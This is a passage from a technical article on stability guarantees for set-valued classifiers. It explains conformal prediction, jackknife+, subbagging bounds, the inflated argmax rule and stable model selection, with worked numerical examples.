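Gan and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite for a reliable interpretation, and measure it partly because the correct interpretation is rarely known. Their results show that stability isn't enough. When they compressed breast cancer data to a few dimensions and grouped the samples, the groups were moderately stable across repetitions, but their accuracy was zero for every method.

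A model that fits badly can produce the same wrong explanation every time. Suppose borrowers under 30 and over 60 default often, and those in between rarely do. A linear model can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with age, so if the two high-risk groups balance each other, it will give age a weight near zero. With enough data, the weight will stay near zero after almost any deletion or random split, and a stability test will support the false conclusion that age has nothing to do with default. Averaging the importance of age over many such models does not help, because they all miss the same pattern.

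## When are two sets of labels consistent, and are consistent sets correct?

A prediction, like an explanation, can stay the same every time the model is retrained and still be wrong. Classifiers that may return several labels help separate consistency from correctness, because both have precise definitions for sets of labels.

A classifier might return several labels because the evidence doesn't single one out. If a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.44 for dog and 0.11 for fox, argmax returns only "cat", even though "dog" is almost as probable. A set-valued classifier can return {cat, dog} for this photograph and a single label for a clearer one. The common top-5 rule is cruder because it returns the five most probable labels however easy the case is. The set {cat, dog} can be read as a claim that the animal is one or the other. This claim is weaker than "cat", so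 it is more likely to be true and less likely to be contradicted by a retrained model.

### Selection stability

Let $\hat S$ be the set that an algorithm returns for an input $x$, and let $\hat S^{\setminus i}$ be the set it returns after retraining without example $i$. In the definition by Soloff and colleagues, the algorithm has selection stability $\delta$ at sample size $n$ if, for every training set of that size and every input $x$,

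$$\frac{\text{number of examples } i \text{ for which } \hat S^{\setminus i} \text{ and } \hat S \text{ share no label}}{n}\;\le\;\delta .$$

The left side is the instability of the input, the fraction of single deletions that give a set with no label in common with the original. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, at most 100 of the 10,000 single deletions can do this, for any input.

If an algorithm always returns one label, the left side is the share of deletions that change that label. One-nearest-neighbor, which copies the label of the closest example, has selection stability $1/n$. The majority algorithm is much less stable. In the earlier example with 501 As and 500 Bs, about half of all deletions reverse its answer, so its $\delta$ is at least that large.

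The definition compares each retrained model only with the original. If the original set is {cat, dog}, one deletion might give {cat} and another {dog}. Both sets are consistent with the original, but they contradict each other. A company that retrains after every deletion request could therefore go from {cat} to {cat, dog} to {dog} without any step counting as a contradiction.

### Three ways to score agreement

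Sharing one label is a lenient test, and Edelhertz and colleagues compare it with two stricter ones. For sets $A$ and $B$, the overlap score divides the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set, and the Jaccard index divides it by the number of labels that appear in either set:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

| Original set | Set after a deletion | Any shared label | Overlap | Jaccard |
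|---|---|---|---|---|
| {cat} | {cat, dog} | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 |
| {cat, dog} | {dog, fox} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| {cat} | {dog} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Instability can be measured as 1 minus the average score over all deletions. If the original answer is {cat}, and 10 of 100 deletions change it to {cat, dog}, the instability is 0 by the first two scores and 0.05 by the Jaccard index.

The scores support different claims to a user. If the set after each deletion shares a label with the original, a developer can say that removing any one training example would not have led to an answer that contradicts this one. But there may be no single label that survives every deletion. An overlap of 1 means that one set contains the other, so the developer can add that retraining could only have broadened or narrowed the answer. The change from {cat, dog} to {dog, fox} does neither, because "fox" replaces "cat". A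 Jaccard index of 1 means that the user would have received the same set. This matters to a doctor who orders a test for every disease on the list, because one extra label means one extra test.

Edelhertz and colleagues usually recommend the overlap score, because one more label can narrowly make it into the set without any change in the ranking of the labels, and they prefer to track set size separately. In their experience, the overlap score rarely gives a different result from the shared-label test, while the Jaccard index is noticeably stricter. Soloff and colleagues leave a stability guarantee based on the Jaccard index as an open problem.

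A classifier that always returns every label passes the shared-label test, and it also scores 1 on the stricter overlap and Jaccard measures. Returning more than half the labels is enough to pass the shared-label test, because any two sets of that size must have a label in common. With ten types of garment, a rule that returns six of them at random has $\delta = 0$. Any report of stability should therefore include the average set size. An empty set always counts as a contradiction, because it shares no label with any set, including another empty one.

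### How conformal prediction gets the truth into the set

Selection stability doesn't involve the true label. Coverage does, since it is the probability that the returned set contains the true label. Conformal prediction builds sets with a coverage that the user chooses, and its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier that has already been trained. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps:

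1. Set aside $n$ labeled cases that the classifier didn't see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the predicted probability of its true label, so that a high score means a bad mistake.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and take as the threshold the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score.
4. For a new input, score each possible label the same way and return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

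With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the classifier returns every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.15, which gives {cat, dog} for the photograph above.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Put the new case's score, computed with its unknown true label, among the 99 calibration scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (This ignores ties.)

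The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Exchangeability may fail when a verbal-autopsy model is calibrated in one region and used in another, because its mistakes may be worse in the new region. The guarantee still holds for a poor classifier, but the sets are less useful. If the classifier's scores are pure noise, the sets are random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label 90% of the time.

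Because the new case is a random draw, coverage is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the true label for A and never for B, overall coverage is 90%, as promised. A person in group B would want 90% coverage for people like her, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee such coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. Developers can require it within each of a few groups they choose in advance.

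### Stable but wrong, correct but unstable

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of foxes that one person labeled "dog". A classifier trained on these data returns {dog} for every fox. Deleting one photograph leaves 999 with the same mistake, so the answer is stable but wrong. Split conformal prediction wouldn't help if the same person labeled the calibration set, because its guarantee would still hold, but for the label that person would give, which for a fox is "dog".

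In the reverse case, with the same groups A and B, the classifier always returns the correct label for A. For everyone in B, it returns {approve} if the training data contain an even number of approved applicants and {reject} if they contain an odd number. Coverage is at least 90% whether or not the labels for B are correct, but deleting any one approved applicant from the training data reverses the label for everyone in B.

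Coverage does limit how common such contradictions are. If the original sets and the retrained sets each miss the true label at most 10% of the time, both contain it at least 80% of the time, and two sets that both contain it share a label. So at most 20% of pairs can be disjoint, averaged over datasets and inputs. Selection stability limits the share of disjoint pairs at every input separately, which coverage can't do, as group B shows.

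### Where stability strengthens coverage

Split conformal prediction has to keep its calibration cases out of training. Leave-one-out methods use every example for both training and calibration. The oldest, the jackknife, predicts a number, so its sets are intervals. It deletes each example $i$ in turn, retrains, and records the new model's error on the deleted example, $R_i = |Y_i - \hat\mu_{-i}(X_i)|$. The interval for a new case is the prediction of the model trained on all the examples, plus or minus roughly the $1-\alpha$ quantile of those errors.

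The jackknife usually works, but its coverage is not guaranteed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, construct an algorithm whose models are always less accurate with $n$ examples than with $n-1$. The leave-one-out errors then underestimate the full model's error, and the coverage is zero. Their method, the jackknife+, replaces the full model's prediction with the leave-one-out predictions. Deleting example $i$ gives a lower value $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i$ and an upper value $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i$. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the interval runs from the 10th smallest lower value to the 90th smallest upper value.

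Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for exchangeable data and any algorithm that ignores the order of its examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this guarantees 80% coverage, although coverage in practice is typically close to 90%. They also show that the guarantee can't be much higher without further assumptions.

Stability is such an assumption. Suppose that deleting an example moves the prediction for a new case by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\nu$. If one widens the jackknife+ interval by $2\varepsilon$ at each end, then

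$$\text{coverage}\ge 1-\alpha-4\sqrt{\nu}.$$

Stability helps because it makes the models used to measure the errors nearly the same as the model trained on all the data. The condition is weaker than tail stability because its probability averages over training sets and new cases. An algorithm with tail stability $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ meets the condition with $\nu=\delta$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new bound exceeds 80% only if the algorithm is stable enough that $\nu$ is below 1/1,600. Barber and colleagues work out the case of $K$-nearest-neighbors, which averages the outcomes of the $K$ closest examples. Deleting a random training example can change the prediction only if it is one of those $K$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\nu = K/n$. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 86% for one neighbor but 77% for ten, which is below the 80% guaranteed without assuming stability. These bounds hold even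 if the predictions are inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide.

*Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) extends these results to a much larger family of methods. Full conformal prediction tests each candidate answer by adding the new case to the training data with that answer and retraining. Ten possible labels require retraining ten times per case, and when the answer is a number, testing every candidate is impossible without shortcuts. The shortcuts treat the new case differently from the training examples, which can ruin coverage.

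Their correction is a tournament in which the new case, with a candidate label attached, plays each training example. The method treats both players in a game alike, for instance by leaving both out of training, and the one that fits the model worse wins. The method rejects the label if the new case wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ games. In any tournament, at most $2\alpha(n+1)$ of the $n+1$ players can win that many, and the new case with its true label is equally likely to be any of the players, so the method rejects the true label with probability at most $2\alpha$. If changing how the method treats one training example rarely moves the new case's score by more than $\varepsilon$, a slightly enlarged set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-3\sqrt{\nu}$.

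Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated linear models with 100 examples and between 20 and 100 features. As the number of features approached the number of examples, the models became unstable and the coverage of the uncorrected shortcuts fell far below 90%, while that of the corrected versions stayed close to 90%. The correction generally takes $n$ times as much computation.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that ordinary conformal prediction also relies on a kind of stability. The argument compares the real algorithm, which sees $n$ labeled cases, with a reference algorithm that also sees the new case and its true label. Suppose that leaving a case out raises the average loss on the omitted cases by at most $\beta$ compared with the reference algorithm. If the reference algorithm's expected loss is at most $\alpha-\beta$, the real algorithm's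 is at most $\alpha$. The proof is short because exchangeability lets us treat the new case as any one of the $n+1$ cases that could have been left out. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, conformal prediction satisfies the condition with $\beta=0$. But this is stability of average loss, and an average can hide a lot, as it did with the parity rule for group B.

### How much do the sets vary between calibration samples?

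The guaranteed coverage is also an average over calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 calibration cases, the finished classifier's coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%.

Set size varies as well. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives a formula for large samples. If $\mathcal L(q)$ is the average set size at threshold $q$, and $f(q)$ is the density of calibration scores there, the standard deviation of the average size across calibration samples is about

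$$\frac{\mathcal L'(q)}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}} .$$

The fraction is the number of labels the sets gain per unit of extra coverage. If one more percentage point of coverage adds 0.2 labels, the fraction is 20. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation is then about 0.19 labels. The paper's own method reduces the variation by using side information about the population, if that information correlates with whether the set contains the true label.

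Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, call the variance of the average set size "set stability". They find that instability is worst in localized methods, which give more weight to calibration cases near the new input to bring coverage closer to the target for each kind of input. Fewer cases then determine each set. A person in group B might get sets that contain the correct label more often but depend more on which few people like her were in the calibration data. The paper's remedy uses labeled data from a related task and unlabeled data from the current one.

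More calibration data also helps. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) tested sets of candidate answers to mathematics problems, where someone or something has to check the calibration answers. Larger calibration samples gave smaller sets that varied substantially less, but required more checking.

These measures concern averages, and the average set size can stay stable while the sets for individual inputs change. In *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026) measured how often two analysts with the same model but separate calibration samples return identical sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the sets were identical for 65% of images, or 87% when both analysts used the same tie-breaking numbers. For four small language models, whose sets contain possible next tokens, the sets were identical in 24% to 55%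 of contexts.

A higher threshold only adds labels, so one analyst's set always contains the other's, and nonempty sets can contradict each other only when the model itself changes. Unless a set is empty, the shared-label and overlap scores are both 1, and only the Jaccard index can fall below 1. The differences are small even for GPT-2, which had the lowest agreement. Its sets averaged 353 tokens and differed by about 20, which would give a Jaccard index of roughly 0.95. These differences come from replacing the whole calibration sample, a much bigger change than deleting one case from it, which moves the threshold at most to the neighboring score.

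Papamichalis and colleagues can make the analysts' sets identical about 90% of the time. The analysts choose a shared random grid in advance, and each rounds the threshold up to the next grid value. Rounding up can only enlarge the sets, so coverage doesn't fall. The sets grew by 17% on ImageNet and by 55% to 59% for three of the language models. For Qwen2.5, which has a very large vocabulary of unlikely tokens, they grew from 97 tokens to 1,165. The rare disagreements also became larger. For Llama, the average difference between two analysts' sets rose from 5 tokens to 15, even though the sets were usually identical. An auditor who needs to certify one fixed classifier might accept these drawbacks, but a user who only wants similar answers would be better off without the rounding.

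Variation also lets a developer choose a favorable result. When Papamichalis and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier 20 times and kept the version with the lowest coverage, its coverage averaged 89.2% instead of 90%. Choosing between methods separately for each input can lower coverage far more. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which, for each input, one randomly chosen method returns an empty set and all the others return every label. With ten methods, each has 90% coverage, but a developer who always picks the smallest set gets zero coverage.

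Hegazy and colleagues prevent this by making the choice stable. The developer picks a method at random, and the set sizes may raise a method's chance of selection to at most $e^\eta$ times a value fixed in advance. If each method has a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, the chosen method's miss rate is at most $\alpha e^\eta$. If the set sizes can at most double a method's chance of selection, choosing among ten methods that each miss 5% of the time gives a miss rate of at most 10%. This kind of stability limits how much the choice depends on the set sizes, but not the effect of removing a training example.

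## How can a classifier be built with a stability guarantee?

A developer has to change the classifier to limit the effect of removing a training example. Soloff, Barber and Willett change both of its steps. They average many models, so that removing an example rarely moves the predicted probabilities far. They also replace argmax with a rule that returns a set of labels, and the sets overlap whenever two lists of probabilities are close.

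Suppose that at most a fraction $\delta$ of deletions move the probabilities by a distance of $\varepsilon$ or more, which is called tail stability. Suppose also that the rule is $\varepsilon$-compatible, meaning that it returns sets with a label in common for any two lists of probabilities less than $\varepsilon$ apart. Then a deletion can produce a contradiction only if it moves the probabilities by $\varepsilon$ or more. At most a fraction $\delta$ of deletions do this, so the classifier has selection stability $\delta$.

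### Averaging over subsamples

Subbagging draws a random subsample of $m$ of the $n$ training examples, trains the base algorithm on it, repeats this many times, and averages the models' predicted probabilities. Soloff and colleagues first analyze an ideal version that averages over every possible subsample. This version is easier to reason about because its output doesn't depend on which subsamples are drawn. Nobody could run it, though, because the number of ways to choose 30,000 images from 60,000 has more than 18,000 digits.

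The majority algorithm shows how averaging improves stability. On the earlier training set of 501 As and 500 Bs, deleting any one A reverses all its predictions, changing the probability of A from 1 to 0. Suppose we instead run the algorithm on every subsample of 501 people and average the results. About 51.3% of the subsamples have more As than Bs, so the average probability of A is 0.513. Deleting an A lowers it by about 0.013, to exactly 0.5, and deleting a B raises it to about 0.525.

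However, averaging alone doesn't make the label stable. Deleting an A leaves the two labels tied, and if ties go to B, argmax still switches from A to B for half of all deletions.

### Why the average barely moves

Let $\rho = m/n$ be the chance that a subsample contains a given example. Let $\hat p_r$ be the list of probabilities for some input from the model trained on subsample $r$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these lists. If we delete example $i$ and average over all subsamples of the same size from the remaining data, we get the average over the original subsamples that didn't contain $i$:

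$$\bar p^{\setminus i} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\hat p_r \mid i \notin r\right].$$

So the change caused by the deletion depends only on how the models with example $i$ differ from those without it. A little algebra turns this into a covariance:

$$\bar p - \bar p^{\setminus i} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\hat p_r,\ \mathbf{1}\{i \in r\}\right).$$

The proof now has to show that these covariances can't be large for many examples at once. Whether a subsample contains one person tells us almost nothing about whether it contains another, so the $n$ memberships are nearly independent. A single quantity can't correlate strongly with many nearly independent ones, because each correlation accounts for a separate part of its variance. For the probability of any one label, this gives

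$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}^2 \le \frac{n}{n-1}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

The factor $n/(n-1)$ allows for the slight dependence between memberships that comes from fixing the subsample size.

It remains to add up the variances for the $L$ labels. A list of probabilities has a squared length of at most 1, and the average list has a squared length of at least $1/L$, so the total variance is at most $1 - 1/L$. Combining these facts gives

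$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left\|\bar p-\bar p^{\setminus i}\right\|^2 \le \frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If a fraction $\delta$ of deletions move the probabilities by at least $\varepsilon$, those deletions alone contribute at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ to the average on the left. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ therefore gives the bound on tail stability:

$$\delta \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

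The proof requires only that the base algorithm's outputs are bounded, which probabilities always are. The bound holds for any training set and any input, even ones chosen to make the predictions as unstable as possible. It doesn't depend on the number of features, and going from two labels to infinitely many only doubles it.

*Stability via resampling* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) extended the result from single numbers to lists and other complex outputs. In one of its examples, researchers had estimated how reunification affected West Germany's economy by building a "synthetic West Germany" as a weighted average of other countries. The United States had a weight of 22% and Denmark had none. Yet removing Denmark from the data reduces the weight of the United States to zero. Subbagging such a method limits how far the weights move on average, as it does for label probabilities.

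The bound can't be much tighter without further assumptions. In the majority example, the average squared change is about 63% of the maximum the bound allows. Soloff and colleagues construct a similar voting rule for any subsample size and show that it comes within a factor of about three of the limit.

The developer does control the subsample size. The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1 with half-size subsamples and 1/9 with subsamples of a tenth of the data. The smaller subsamples make the bound one-ninth as large, but each model learns from far fewer examples and is likely to be less accurate. Standard bagging leaves out only about 37% of the examples each time, so its bound is about 1.7 times as large as with half-size subsamples.

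The bound holds for every algorithm, but it is weak for some. Even without averaging, one-nearest-neighbor's prediction at a given test point changes for at most one of the $n$ possible deletions of a single training point, which is better than the theorem guarantees after subbagging. The theorem guarantees a level of stability, but not that subbagging makes an algorithm more stable.

### What one influential example can still do

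The bound limits the average squared change, so a few examples may still have large effects. Soloff and colleagues show that bagging can't guarantee that deleting the most influential example changes the output by less than $\rho$. They use an algorithm that outputs 1 if the input appears in its training data and 0 otherwise. If the input matches exactly one training example, half-size subsamples contain that example half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Deleting the example lowers the average to 0.

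This matters for Black and Fredrikson's fairness argument because their measure depends on the most influential training example. If a decision about someone depends on one stranger's data, it would be little comfort to them that the other 59,999 examples hardly affect it.

Averaging still protects some people from even the most influential stranger. With half-size subsamples, an applicant's average probability of approval is the midpoint between the average over subsamples that contain the stranger and the average over those that don't. If the overall average is 0.8, the average without the stranger must be at least 0.6, because the average with him can't exceed 1. Deleting him therefore can't reverse the decision. With two labels, the same is true whenever the average probability is above 0.75, or above 0.55 if each subsample contains a tenth of the data. High confidence from a single network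 doesn't guarantee this, since confident predictions flipped in Black and Fredrikson's experiments.

### The inflated argmax

The remaining problem is near-ties. Soloff and colleagues handle them with the inflated argmax, which returns every label that could win clearly after a small change in the probabilities. With three labels, the possible lists of probabilities form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one label. Around each corner is a region of clear wins. For label $j$, this region contains every list in which $j$ leads all the other labels by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$:

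$$R_j = \left\{v : v_j \ge \max_{k\ne j} v_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2}\right\}.$$

For a list $w$, the inflated argmax returns the labels whose regions are less than $\varepsilon$ away:

$$\mathrm{argmax}^{\varepsilon}(w) = \left\{j : \mathrm{dist}(w, R_j) < \varepsilon\right\}.$$

The result always includes the label with the highest probability. A larger $\varepsilon$ can add labels but never removes any. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the rule reduces to argmax.

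With two labels, the rule returns both if their probabilities differ by less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, which is about 0.035 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The loan applicant with probabilities of 0.501 for "approve" and 0.499 for "reject" gets both labels, and still gets both if a deletion swaps the two numbers. An applicant with 0.52 and 0.48 gets only "approve". In the majority example, the original answer is {A, B}. Deleting an A leaves {A, B}, and deleting a B gives {A}, so no deletion contradicts the original answer.

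For two labels, $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ is the smallest threshold that works. If the probabilities move by less than $\varepsilon$, the gap between them changes by less than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Switching from "approve" alone to "reject" alone requires the gap to go from at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ in favor of approval to at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ against it, a change of at least $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. With any smaller threshold, a move shorter than $\varepsilon$ could reverse the answer.

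### Why nearby lists give overlapping sets

Compatibility follows from the definition if one of the two sets contains a single label. The rule returns only "coat" exactly when the list is inside the region where coat clearly wins. Any other list less than $\varepsilon$ away from this list is therefore less than $\varepsilon$ away from that region, so its set also contains "coat".

The case where both sets contain several labels is harder. Suppose a model gives coat and pullover 0.263 each, and dress and shirt 0.237 each. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rule returns {coat, pullover}. If the two pairs trade places, it returns {dress, shirt}, which contradicts the first set. But all four probabilities have moved by 0.026, so the distance between the two lists of probabilities is 0.052, just over $\varepsilon$. If we shrink the gap between the pairs until the distance is below 0.05, the rule returns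 all four labels for both lists.

The general proof works the same way. If two sets have no label in common, the labels near the top of one list must be below the cutoff in the other, and vice versa. Soloff and colleagues add up the squares of the changes this requires and show that the total is at least $\varepsilon^2$.

### Computing the set

The definition involves a distance to each region, but the set can be found quickly without calculating any of these distances. The probabilities can be pictured as a bar chart.

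1. Place a horizontal line at the top of the highest bar and lower it. At each height, let $\ell_1$ be the total length of the bars above the line, and let $\ell_2^2$ be the sum of the squares of those lengths.
2. Stop when $\ell_1^2 + \ell_2^2 = \varepsilon^2$.
3. Lower the line by a further $\ell_1 - \varepsilon/\sqrt2$, and return every label whose bar rises above it.

There is also a formula for the final height. Let $k$ be the number of bars that reach the line where it stops in step 2, let $A_1$ be the mean of their probabilities, and let $A_2$ be the mean of the squares of those probabilities. Then

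$$\text{cutoff} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2} + A_1 - \sqrt{k+1}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{k} + A_1^2 - A_2}.$$

For the probabilities 0.345, 0.345 and 0.31, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the line stops at about 0.325, and each of the two tallest bars extends 0.0204 above it. So $\ell_1$ is 0.0408, and the line goes down by another 0.0055 to 0.319. The third label's probability is below this cutoff, so the rule returns only the first two labels.

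A simpler alternative, the fixed-margin rule, returns every label whose probability is within $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ of the highest. It is also $\varepsilon$-compatible, but its cutoff for these probabilities is 0.3096, so it returns all three labels.

The third label's probability is close to each of the others, but the label is not close to winning. If it had one rival with a probability of 0.345, a move of 0.0498 would be enough to make it the clear winner. With two such rivals, both of their probabilities have to fall, and the shortest move is 0.0574, which is more than $\varepsilon$. The fixed-margin rule compares each label only with the leader, so the second rival doesn't affect its result.

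| Predicted probabilities | Labels returned by the fixed-margin rule | Labels returned by the inflated argmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.345, 0.345, 0.31 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 3 |

### Could another rule return smaller sets?

Soloff and colleagues prove that the inflated argmax returns a single label as often as possible among rules that are $\varepsilon$-compatible, always include the most probable label, and treat the labels alike. Treating labels alike means that swapping two labels' probabilities swaps their membership in the set. If any such rule returns only one label for a list of probabilities, the inflated argmax returns only that label too.

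To prove this, suppose another rule returns only "coat" for some list. If we swap the probabilities of coat and pullover, the rule must return only "pullover". The two outputs share no label, so compatibility requires the two lists to be at least $\varepsilon$ apart. That distance is $\sqrt2$ times the gap between the two probabilities, so the gap is at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. The same argument works for every other label, so coat leads all of them by at least that much, and the inflated argmax returns only "coat".

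This result doesn't cover the size of sets with more than one label. It also doesn't favor the inflated argmax over the fixed-margin rule, since both return a single label for exactly the same lists. The case for the inflated argmax, which is more complicated, depends on a separate theorem that its set is never larger than the fixed-margin set. With two labels the sets are identical, and with three they rarely differ, but the advantage grows with the number of labels. For randomly generated probabilities and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inflated argmax sets were on average 78% as large as the fixed-margin sets with 25 labels and 48% as large with 100.

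A classifier need not treat the labels alike. For example, a lender could return only "approve" when approval leads by any margin, only "reject" when rejection leads by at least $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, and both labels otherwise. This rule is also $\varepsilon$-compatible, and it might suit a lender who wants to give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

### The combined guarantee

Ideal subbagging followed by the inflated argmax has selection stability

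$$\delta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For the 60,000 training images and ten labels of Fashion-MNIST, with half-size subsamples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$,

$$\delta = 400 \times \frac{0.9}{59{,}999} \times 1 \approx 0.006 .$$

For any image whatsoever, then, at most 360 of the 60,000 possible deletions could give a set that contradicts the original.

A developer can also choose $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, which shows how large $\varepsilon$ must be on a smaller dataset. A lender with 1,000 past borrowers, two labels and half-size subsamples needs $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to guarantee $\delta = 0.05$. The classifier then returns both labels whenever the more likely one has a probability below about 53.5%. For $\delta = 0.01$, that limit rises to about 58%. If most applicants are close calls, the classifier will be very stable but will seldom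 give the lender a single label to act on.

### How many subsamples does it take?

All of this assumes an average over every possible subsample. A real system uses some number $B$ of random subsamples, and the luck of the draw adds noise to the probabilities. In an appendix, Soloff and colleagues give the bound for this case:

$$\delta = \frac{1-1/L}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \frac{16e^2}{B}\right).$$

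The new term makes a large difference. $16e^2$ is about 118, so with the Fashion-MNIST settings and 1,000 subsamples, the bound is 42.6. Since $\delta$ is a fraction of deletions, any bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The bound falls below 1 at about 42,800 subsamples and reaches 0.05 at about 970,000.

Soloff and colleagues used 1,000 subsamples in their experiment on these images. The 0.006 figure therefore describes an ideal method that they didn't run. Any stability they observed is evidence about that dataset and network rather than a consequence of the theorem. Training the models took four hours on ten processors. With a million subsamples, it would take months on the same hardware, although a developer could shorten this by using more processors to train more models at once.

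Part of the problem is the constant factor $e^2$, which comes from a general inequality for random vectors. A more direct calculation gives a much smaller constant. The noise from using a limited number of subsamples has mean zero, so its expected square adds to the squared change that the deletion causes. The expected squared noise is at most $(1-1/L)/B$ in each of the two averages, before and after the deletion, and at most four times that in their difference. This replaces $16e^2$ with 4.

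| Number of subsamples | Bound on δ with $16e^2/B$ | Bound on δ with $4/B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.6 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Every possible subsample | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With the smaller constant, about 33,000 subsamples are enough for $\delta = 0.05$, but 1,000 still give no guarantee. So many are needed because halving the typical size of the random noise takes four times as many models. Edelhertz and colleagues point out that this noise can even make an already stable classifier less stable than it was before subbagging. Barber, Soloff and Willett, in *Algorithmic stability for regression & classification*, list as an open question whether stability requires this much computation.

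### Choosing among models

The same method can stabilize the choice of a model. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2025), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, treat each candidate model as a label. They run a model selection procedure on many subsamples and weight each candidate by the share of subsamples on which the procedure selects it. The inflated argmax then returns a set of candidates. Selection stability and the bound both apply here too, with candidate models in place of labels.

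Candidates can be sets of features, decision trees or equations. Their number hardly affects the bound, which matters because 20 features give more than a million possible sets. The computation also stays manageable, because a procedure that selects one model for each of $B$ subsamples gives at most $B$ candidates a weight above zero.

This addresses the problem of interchangeable features, such as the two records of income that swapped places when one borrower's data was removed. Adrian and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on features 1 and 3. Feature 2 is nearly a copy of feature 1, and features 4 and 5 are nearly copies of feature 3. Six pairs of features could therefore predict the outcome about equally well, and each might be selected in about a sixth of the subsamples. Argmax picks one pair more or less by chance. Stability selection, an established method that keeps every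 feature chosen often enough, may return all five features as a single model, which wrongly suggests that all of them are needed. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the inflated argmax returns the six pairs. A scientist can read this as "feature 1 or 2, together with feature 3, 4 or 5", which accurately describes what the data can and can't distinguish.

The guarantee covers only whether the selections contradict each other, not whether the set contains the true model, so it holds even if none of the candidates is true. Older methods for returning sets of models instead aim to include the best one with high probability, but they need assumptions about how the data arose.

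Useful guarantees are also harder to get here, because scientific datasets are often small. Adrian and colleagues applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells. Each candidate was a graph of connections between the proteins. They drew 10,000 subsamples of 700 cells and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 to match the stability of a rule that always returns the top two graphs. The resulting bound is about 69. It would still be about 39 with unlimited subsamples, because each subsample contains 92% of the data.

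Half-size subsamples would help, but not enough for the method to return a single graph from weights as evenly spread as those in the actual analysis. Even with an unlimited number of subsamples, guaranteeing $\delta = 0.05$ requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16, and the method would return a single graph only if that graph's weight exceeded every other graph's by more than 11 percentage points. The leading graph had a weight of 9.3%, and the runner-up, which differed from it by one connection, had 8.5%.

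## How well do these methods work in practice?

The theorem guarantees nothing for the number of subsamples most developers can run, so the evidence for subbagging and the inflated argmax comes from experiments. On clothing images, the two together eliminated every contradiction the researchers looked for. On death records, they also worked well for unstable classifiers, but subbagging alone made the stable classifiers less stable.

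### Clothing images

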